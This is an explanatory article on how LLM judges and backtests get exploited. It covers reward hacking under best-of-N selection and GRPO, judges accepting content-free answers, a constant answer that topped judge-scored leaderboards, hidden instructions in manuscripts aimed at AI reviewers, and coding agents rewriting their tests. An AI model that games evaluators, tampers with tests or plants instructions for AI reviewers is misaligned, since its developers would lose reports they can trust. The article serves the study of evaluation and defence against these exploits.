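# How LLM judges and historical backtests are exploited, and what changes when systems are scored on future outcomes

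## What does it mean to exploit a judge or overfit a backtest?

An automated evaluator is a program that scores an AI system's output without a person reading it. One widely used kind, the LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that reads another system's output and scores or accepts it. Another, the backtest, replays past events and scores what a system would have predicted or done. Developers use both because human grading is slow and costly, and waiting for real events is slower still. Both produce a score within minutes, which developers then use to train, select or rank systems. Through this process, a system can gain a higher score without becoming more skilled at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

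### LLM judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges and described three ways to use them. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a numerical score. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution to compare with; a judge that receives none is called reference-free. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but its scores shift when the developer changes the judge model.

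An LLM judge can grade much more accurately when it has a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. With the default instructions it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, and with a reference solution in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve basic problems of this kind when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. The model is now old and ten questions is a small sample. But the same study found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other, so a judge can do well on average and still be usually wrong on one type of question.

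A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. A rubric for medical answers might give five points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, two for asking about current medication, and minus four for naming a dose without a warning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such yes-or-no criteria atomic. Analytic rubrics instead grade several dimensions on a scale, and holistic rubrics give a single overall verdict. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), yes-or-no criteria are appealing because every task can have its own and the judge no longer has to calibrate a number. In the notation of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a check against an answer key is a rubric with one criterion of weight one.

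Judges have two main uses. The older one is ranking, as when Zheng and colleagues wanted to know which chatbot people would prefer without paying people to vote. The other is supplying the reward in training, where the judge's verdicts change the system being judged. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a key or by running tests, but research reports have no key. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that writes such reports. Its developers worked out that a large model would need dozens of calls to mark one report against its full rubric, so they trained a dedicated rubric judge and made it the main source of reward.

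### Backtests

A backtest assumes that the model reasons only from information available at a chosen reference date, although the tester already knows the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) makes this assumption part of its definition.

To backtest a forecasting system, a developer might set the reference date at 1 June 2024, let the system search only documents from before that day, and ask for the probability that Donald Trump will win the presidential election in November. Trump won, so a forecast of 70% gets a Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better) of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A forecast of 40% gets 0.36. The developer can put hundreds of such questions to a new model in an afternoon. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give this speed as the reason researchers backtest,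 since questions about future events can take months or years to resolve.

The practice is older in trading. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines a backtest as a historical simulation of an investment strategy, which computes the profits and losses the strategy would have made. One of its examples is the rule of crossing moving averages, under which a trader owns a share whenever its average price over the last *m* days is above its average over the last *n* days, where *m* is less than *n*. Running the rule over ten years of prices produces a profit or a loss for each day. Language models now take the place of such rules. In the benchmark from *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), an LLM agent starts with $100,000, reads prices and headlines after every fifth market close and places orders, which the simulator fills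 at the next morning's opening price. The benchmark uses market data from 2020, 2022 and 2026.

### How optimisation acts on a score

A system can exploit a judge or overfit a backtest without intending anything. In optimisation, a person or program produces variants and keeps the higher-scoring ones or makes them more likely. The policy is the model trained or selected using the score.

The simplest method is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to a question, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. In prompt search, the developer instead tries many wordings of the instructions and keeps the one whose answers score best. Trading researchers choose a strategy's settings, such as *m* and *n* in the moving-average rule, in the same way. Bailey and colleagues describe searches through thousands or even millions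 of combinations.

This kind of selection often helps at first. As N grows, though, the highest score increasingly goes to the answer that the judge overrates most. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues found that, for a broad class of such methods, real quality inevitably rises and then declines.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the policy. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and an evaluator scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result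 less likely. If a yes-or-no judge accepts two answers in a group of ten, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each accepted answer gets +2 and each rejected one gets −0.5.

If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +2, because the formula's only information about correctness is the judge's verdict. This is why GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, errors included, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks. If wrong answers of a certain style pass more often than other answers, the policy writes more of them in the next round, whereas best-of-N selection can only pick out mistakes the policy already makes.

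### A worked example

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them right. An LLM judge accepts 190 of the correct answers and 160 of the 800 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 160 out of 800, or 20%. Of the 350 answers it accepts, 190, or 54%, are correct. The judge is useful because a developer who discards the answers it rejects raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 54%.

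The developer then optimises the policy against the judge. In this invented case, the policy learns nothing about the subject, so it still answers 200 questions correctly and the judge still accepts 190 of those answers. But the 800 wrong answers take on whatever features the judge mistakes for quality, and the judge now accepts 720 of them.

| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
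| Correct answers accepted (of 200) | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 800) | 160 | 720 |
| Pass rate | 35% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 54% | 21% |

The judge has the same weights and instructions in both columns, but its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 90% because the rate also depends on which wrong answers the judge is given. A rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate at the end. The judge is also no longer useful as a filter, since an accepted answer is now hardly more likely to be correct than one picked at random. Gupta and Joshi measure the strength of a checker's signal as the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and here that difference falls from 75 percentage points to 5.

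A developer who watches only the pass rate sees it rise from 35% to 91% and has no reason to stop. To discover that accuracy has not changed, the developer needs a held-out check, which is a measure of correctness that neither the policy nor the judge has access to.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether it also counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Skalse and colleagues, as summarised by Wang, Tian and colleagues, reserve the term for cases in which real performance falls while the proxy is being optimised, which would exclude this example. A broader definition also covers cases in which the score rises and real performance stays the same. The broader definition is more useful to a developer who has paid for an improvement and not received it.

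### Four routes to an undeserved score

The policy in the example got its score by triggering the evaluator's errors. This works against any fixed evaluator, meaning a judge, rubric, test set or historical record that stays the same while systems are optimised against it. The errors can be as simple as a judge's tendency to reward length, a confident tone or tidy formatting.

A system can also see the answer in advance. A model whose training data include an election result needs no forecasting skill to get that election right. In a backtest this is called look-ahead leakage, and *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) traces it in trading agents to retrieved news, the agent's stored memory and the model's weights. The evaluator may be working perfectly when it marks such an answer correct, but it is a mistake to treat the answer as a prediction.

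A system can also score well by luck if it gets enough tries. Someone answering ten yes-or-no questions by coin flip gets at least eight right about 5% of the time. Among fifty such people, the chance that at least one does so is 94%, and if only the best record is published, it looks like skill. Bailey and colleagues call the financial version backtest overfitting, which means picking, from many tries, the strategy that fits the accidents of a finite past record. Luck also has a large effect on the returns of current trading agents. When Wang ran one model twice, changing only the random seed, the two returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

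Finally, a system can influence the outcome or whoever records it. A coding agent with permission to edit files can rewrite the tests meant to check its code. Gupta and Joshi list this kind of access as one of four points where errors enter the training loop. A forecaster with money or an audience can help bring about the event it predicted. A system in a backtest can't change past events, but it may be able to change the file that describes them.

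Developers need to know whether a high score comes from luck, the judge's errors, or the model's memory of the test period, because each has a different remedy. If the system is tested on new questions with the same judge, a lucky score will usually disappear, but a score that depends on the judge's errors will remain. That score should also drop if the judge is replaced with a sufficiently different one. Neither step reliably exposes a model that remembers the test period, because it may also have read about the answers to new questions from that period. To detect this, developers need to test the model on events that happened after its training.

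Wang, Tian and colleagues group exploits differently, by what the policy targets: surface features of the text, shortcuts that imitate sound reasoning, the judge itself, or the surrounding environment of tests and logs. Most exploits in the first three groups trigger the evaluator's errors, and tampering with the environment is a way of acting on the record. Their scheme has no separate category for luck. That is understandable in a survey of what optimised models learn to do, but luck can put a system at the top of a ranking without any training.

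### Prospective scoring

The alternative to a fixed evaluator is prospective scoring, which means scoring predictions recorded before the outcome existed. Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard for forecasters. The system answers questions while they are still open, and its answers are graded after the events have happened. The grading usually uses a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true probability.

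Bailey and colleagues describe an early example of testing on future data in finance. The researchers Leinweber and Sisk presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on prices that nobody had yet seen. They called this "model sequestration". Live trading arenas now test LLM agents in a similar way, by having them trade on prices and news as they arrive. Wang points out that such an arena cannot leak future data, because that data doesn't exist yet, and that each trading day happens only once. A developer can test a thousand variants on last year's prices and pick the best, but a live arena scores only the variants that are running when the prices arrive.

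Scoring a forecast on future outcomes requires a resolver, which is the person, program or model that decides what happened. For a share price, the resolver reads a number from an exchange. For a question such as whether two governments have "reached an agreement", the resolver has to interpret reports, and if a language model does the interpreting, the prospective score still depends on an LLM judge.

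## Which errors can be exploited in a judge that nobody has trained against?

An LLM judge makes errors even before anyone optimises a policy against it. Researchers measure these errors by giving the judge a fixed set of outputs whose quality they already know. Random errors do limited harm because a policy cannot reliably exploit them. The exploitable errors are systematic, meaning that the judge overrates some kind of text on most questions.

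### Answers with nothing in them

Researchers found the plainest example by accident, during a training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A small policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each response by comparing it with the correct answer and replying yes or no. Partway through, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). When the researchers tested the finished policy on 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses contained only a short heading of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge passed about 90% of the policy's responses.

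Giving the judge the correct answer every time made no difference here, although a reference solution prevented most of GPT-4's grading errors in the MT-Bench study.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether other judges had the same flaw, this time without training anything against them. They paired each of ten responses with about 18,000 questions from five test sets, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. The responses were blanks, punctuation and stock opening phrases in several languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table shows each judge's average false-positive rate, its highest rate for any one response on any one test set, and its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

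| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge (trained grader) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier (trained grader) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
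| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |
| Multi-sub RM (trained grader) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 32B (hardened) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM 7B (hardened) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

All the general-purpose models in the table now have successors, which may do better, but the mismatch between the last two columns is the more lasting result. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The agreement test used ordinary attempts at the questions, which are hardly ever blank, so a developer who validates a judge on normal output would never see the problem.

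A judge with a low average can still have high rates on some test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 5% on three of the test sets but reached 26% and 28% on the two harder mathematics sets.

Larger judges were often no safer than smaller ones when Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with human verdicts barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.10). The false-positive rate jumped at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, where agreement was also good, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

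Their tentative explanation is that a large model tends to solve the problem itself, then accepts the response because its own solution matches the reference answer, without having used the response. If so, removing the question from the judge's instructions should help, since the judge would have nothing to solve. When the question was removed, the 72-billion model's rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on a set of harder problems. But the smaller 7-billion judge improved as well, so the test doesn't show that self-solving is the cause. The remedy is also of limited use outside mathematics, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. On one of the general reasoning sets, the large model still accepted half of the empty responses.

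Asking the judges to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 13% to 40%.

Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution to each, kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task, and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They added these examples to the original set and fine-tuned on the result, which produced the two hardened judges at the bottom of the table. Both judges kept their agreement with human graders, so they had not just learned to reject everything.

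Much of the improvement came without the extra examples. Multi-sub RM, which starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model and uses the original 160,000 answers without the additions, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untuned model. The additions mainly helped in the worst cases, lowering the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new training data, though they closely resemble examples that did. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking next at cues that come late in a solution, such as a show of checking one's work.

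Banning a list of phrases would be a poor substitute for retraining the judge, because similar phrases can also work. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to three of their known openings and tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted the most successful one on half of the arithmetic questions.

### One answer for every question

Content-free text fools a judge that marks answers one at a time against a key. Most public leaderboards have the judge choose the better of two answers, and in 2024 a different kind of empty answer beat those. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered what they call a null model, a program of a few lines that returns the same text whatever the question, on three benchmarks that used GPT-4 Turbo as judge. (The first author is not the Zheng of the MT-Bench study.) AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions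 and reports a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers the system's answer to a reference model's. Arena-Hard-Auto does the same with 500 questions, and MT-Bench gives marks out of ten.

Their first attempts were texts that praised themselves or asked for a high mark, and the judge was not taken in: the win rates stayed under 1%. The attempt that succeeded imitated the layout of the form in which the judge receives the two answers, so that the judge mistook where the real answers began and ended. A version written by hand won 76.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's main measure. The researchers then ran an automatic search for a better opening, using GPT-4's responses as a guide, and got this far:

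| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search ran on public questions from outside the benchmarks, and the resulting text still worked on the benchmarks, so keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of exploit. Keeping the wording of the judge's instructions secret didn't help much either. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a text optimised on reworded instructions still won 92% of comparisons under the original ones. A filter for improbable text, with its threshold set to accept all of GPT-4 Turbo's genuine answers, let the handwritten version through.

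Skill at following instructions seems to have been part of the weakness. The handwritten text won only 2.9% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as judge and 0.4% with the 70-billion one, so a developer who had tried nothing else would have called both judges robust. After an automatic search aimed at those judges, both win rates were about 95%.

Both the judge and the leaderboards have since changed. The later version of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and offers a correction for style, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. It is unclear whether the constant-answer result led to any of these changes. New prompts alone would not have stopped an answer that ignored the prompts, so any protection would have to come from the newer judges.

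### Instructions addressed to the reviewer

Outside the laboratory, some researchers tried a cruder method on the language models that reviewers had begun to use to help assess submissions. They hid instructions to the models in their manuscripts, in white or microscopic type that a person would overlook. Readers noticed these instructions in the summer of 2025. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained a demand for a favourable review, three a request to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained an outline of the strengths that the review should praise.

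The simplest of these probably achieved nothing. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small test of one instruction found in a real paper. The language model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to, and it rated the paper very highly with or without the hidden text. Other wordings do work on some systems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses reported across several review systems.

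A program can find hidden text. A tool called PhantomLint reads the page twice, once from the file's contents and once from an image of the page as a reader would see it. It treats any text that appears only in the file as suspect, and a second program checks whether that text looks like an instruction. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on attacks of this kind, notes that the method depends on how accurately the tool reads the image and could be expensive for a venue with thousands of submissions.

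No such check catches an author who merely rewrites the paper to suit the reviewer. In a study that the *Arms Race* survey cites, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Such a paper contains nothing hidden, and rewriting it is arguably not improper, since authors have always polished their prose.

### Length, style, order and authorship

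This preference for presentation over content is the most common form of judge bias. It is also the hardest to separate from good judgement, because clear organisation does make an answer better, up to a point.

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues measured the effect of presentation separately from correctness. They trained a small model to write preambles, extra instructions that a second, unchanged model reads before it answers a question. The judge saw only the answers. With the preambles, the average MT-Bench mark for one answering model, Command R7B, rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of ten, but its accuracy did not rise (45.9% of answers were correct without the preambles and 44.2% with them). Expert annotators' ratings of the two sets differed by only 0.02, and the researchers attributed the judge's higher marks to better structure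 and presentation.

This required training against one judge, but the gain carried over to judges that had played no part in the training. The average score given by GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.40 to 6.71, and that given by a Claude model rose from 9.02 to 9.44, so different judges evidently share some preferences. The usual correction is style control, which estimates how much features such as length and formatting contribute to a win and removes that part from the score. It can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. People are also swayed by presentation, and LMArena applies style control to rankings based on human votes too, as its *Arena-Rank* mentions.

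Length is the best-known of these features. The developers of AlpacaEval compared their judges with human annotators on pairs in which one answer was clearly longer. Their documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* reproduces, gives the longer answer a 68% chance of winning with their original GPT-4 judge and 64% with humans. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority 62% of the time. It is not obvious, then, how much of the judge's preference is an error and how much is a faithful copy of human taste. (The developers add that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy.)

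AlpacaEval corrects for length with the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a system would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. This correction raised the correlation with rankings by human vote from 0.93 to 0.98. It also undeservedly favored the constant answer, which was short, raising the handwritten version's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%.

More recent results suggest that crude padding no longer raises a judge's marks. When Alazraki and colleagues padded Command R7B's answers, the average mark from their main judge rose only from 7.29 to 7.31, and the average from GPT-4o-mini fell from 6.40 to 5.61. These results don't rule out length bias, because padding makes an answer worse as well as longer. They also don't test answers that are longer because they include more plausible detail.

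The order of two answers can also affect a judge's verdict. Zheng, Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo tended to favour the first answer and Llama 3 70B the second, while Llama 3 8B showed little preference. Because the direction depends on the model, no fixed adjustment would suit every judge. AlpacaEval instead randomises the order, so the effect of position roughly cancels out over its 805 questions. Randomising doesn't remove the bias from a single comparison, so a developer who wants to trust a single verdict has to run the comparison in both orders and discard the result if the verdict changes.

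Finally, a judge may favour text that resembles its own. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that an evaluator such as GPT-4 may be biased towards models fine-tuned on its output. The effect on a ranking depends on which systems are being compared. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model, so any preference for its own text would count against every other system, though less against those trained to produce similar text. Using judges from two developers, as the later Arena-Hard does, makes a ranking less dependent on one model's biases, but only to the extent that the two judges make different errors.

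### Good on average, poor at choosing

Developers often cite a correlation between rankings of whole systems, such as AlpacaEval's 0.98, as evidence that a judge is sound. Best-of-N selection is a different task, because the judge has to pick the best of several, often similar, answers to the same question.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and four answers to a hard question have 0.34, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28. A judge gives 90 points to every answer to the easy question and 30 to every answer to the hard one. Across the eight answers, the correlation between its scores and true quality is above 0.99, but the scores are useless for choosing among the four answers to either question because all four get the same score.

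Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, looked for this pattern in real data. He took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from versions of Llama, and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. As an approximation of true quality, he used scores that came with the data. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 over all answers. Selection depends on the differences between answers to the same prompt, so he then subtracted the prompt's average from each score. This lowered the correlation to 0.27.

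He expresses the practical value of the judge as recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

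This had two causes. First, 81% of the variation in quality was between prompts, so a judge can get a respectable overall correlation by noticing which prompts produce good answers. Second, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, although it could use any number up to 100. As a result, two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons, and the choice between tied answers is random.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't fix this. Landesberg applied a standard correction that stretches and compresses the scale but keeps the scores in the same order. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average across five judges, but recovery barely changed, because the correction can't reverse a judge's ranking of two answers.

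Asking the judge to compare two answers directly was more promising. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were easy, including 500 that set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one, which makes both improvements look larger. With four candidates, comparing every pair takes six calls, while scoring each answer takes four. Under a fixed token budget, full pairwise comparison did worse than simple scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

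Recovery also varied by judge, from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts, so a strong judge can be useful for selection. For all five judges, though, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts. Landesberg estimates that in this setting the within-prompt correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 before selecting among four answers brings a worthwhile gain.

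The choice of test answers can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart. In practice, the candidates in best-of-N selection usually come from one policy and closely resemble each other. Landesberg tested that case on only 24 prompts, with GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. Recovery was 2.2%, even though the overall correlation was 0.70, which most developers would find reassuring.

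## What happens when a model is trained against a judge?

The classic measurement of how optimisation affects quality predates LLM judges. It used reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and give each answer a single score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set out to track real quality as a policy's score rose. Paying people to grade every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth, or gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

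The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked and then fell, both under best-of-N selection and under reinforcement learning. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when every answer is as probable as before and grows as the probabilities change. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the change in gold score follows

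best-of-N selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation cuts into the gain. Both depend on the reward model. Under the first formula the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished at twice that distance. Beyond that point the developer would have done better to leave the policy alone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

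Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from that point, but in this experiment the penalty worked no better than stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not arrive at an explicit law for its effect.

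Simple noise would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus a random error independent of quality, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If quality and error have equal variance, half of any rise in the score comes from better quality. The policy improves more slowly than its score, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues saw it get worse, so either the errors were not normally distributed or they were related to something in the answers.

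### Random errors mostly slow learning down

Studies of LLM judges and automatic checkers have since sharpened this distinction. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an evaluator's errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if the chance of a mistaken verdict depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is correct. The effect of such errors on training follows from a short calculation.

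Let FPR be the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a wrong answer earns FPR on average and a correct answer earns 1 − FNR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If a share *p* of the answers in a group is correct, the average reward is FPR + pJ. GRPO subtracts this average, which leaves a correct answer with (1 − p)J and a wrong answer with −pJ. With a perfect judge, these values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J without changing its direction. The false-positive rate affects the signal only through J, because the subtraction removes the part of the reward that every answer receives.

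In the earlier worked example, J was 0.75 before optimisation. With a fifth of the answers correct, a correct answer would get +0.6 on average instead of +0.8, and a wrong one −0.15 instead of −0.2. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor again, so J is exact only for methods that leave out that step.)

When J is positive, the policy should still learn, but more slowly. When J is zero, the verdicts carry no information. When it is negative, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training destroys whatever skill the policy had. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues derived these three cases and confirmed them on programming tasks. Training can work even with many wrong verdicts. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which lowers J to 0.2, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from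 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained with clean rewards.

But even random errors can do more harm than J predicts. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, where J is 0.4. Rad and colleagues found that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same J. And a developer with a fixed training budget may never recover the lost time. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points from random errors, depending heavily on the model, although part of that may come from their training settings.

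### Errors that a policy can trigger

When errors are systematic, the J that a developer measured at the start stops applying, because the policy learns to produce whatever triggers them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect by choosing a task on which a program can check every answer perfectly: adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They damaged the checker in controlled ways and, for each kind of damage, trained two models with a variant of GRPO. They then tested the models on 500 new sums with the undamaged checker. The table shows the share of correct answers.

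| Error that the researchers built into the checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
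| Accepts anything that contains the name of a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the Qwen model got about 21% of such sums right at the sampling setting used in training. After it was rewarded for giving the name of the programming language, it could do almost none of them. Training with a checker that randomly passed half of all wrong answers lowered its accuracy by only three points.

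In the last two rows, the reward was for a single word, but the results differ widely because the reward strengthened a whole way of answering along with the word. The policy rewarded for the polite word opened its answer politely and then did the arithmetic as usual. Rewarding the name of a programming language produced answers that were useless for the task, because the policy wrote something resembling a program, which was never run, and followed it with a made-up result.

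Egashira and colleagues quantified this with a measure they call conditional advantage. They took the answers that contain the trigger, scored them with the true checker, and averaged how much better or worse each one was than the other answers to its question. A positive value means the trigger tends to accompany correct work. They then trained OLMo once for each of dozens of three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, while those with a positive value led to a plateau, in which accuracy improved and then stuck below the level of clean training. The plateau arises because once nearly every answer contains the trigger, nearly all get the same reward, and subtracting the group average leaves almost nothing to learn from.

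How often the phrase occurs before training also matters. Two of the phrases had almost the same negative value, −0.13 and −0.14. The one that appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers reduced final accuracy to 2%, while the one that appeared in 5.9% did no visible damage, and final accuracy was 89%. A policy has to produce a trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model in the same study never wrote the name of the programming language, so the flaw that ruined the other models didn't affect it.

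The clearest evidence against judging a checker by its error rate comes from changing its tolerance for near misses. The researchers removed half of the tolerated range, so that the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the errors now all pushed the model in one direction.

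Wrongly rejecting answers did far less harm, even in an extreme case. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic. OLMo learned to use repetitive English filler that confused the language detector.

Using the true checker on one training step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. To prevent a collapse, the researchers had to use it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. A trigger that worked only half the time was harmless. The main results held across three repetitions and on a 32-billion-parameter model. However, they come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers planted, and a real judge has many flaws at once.

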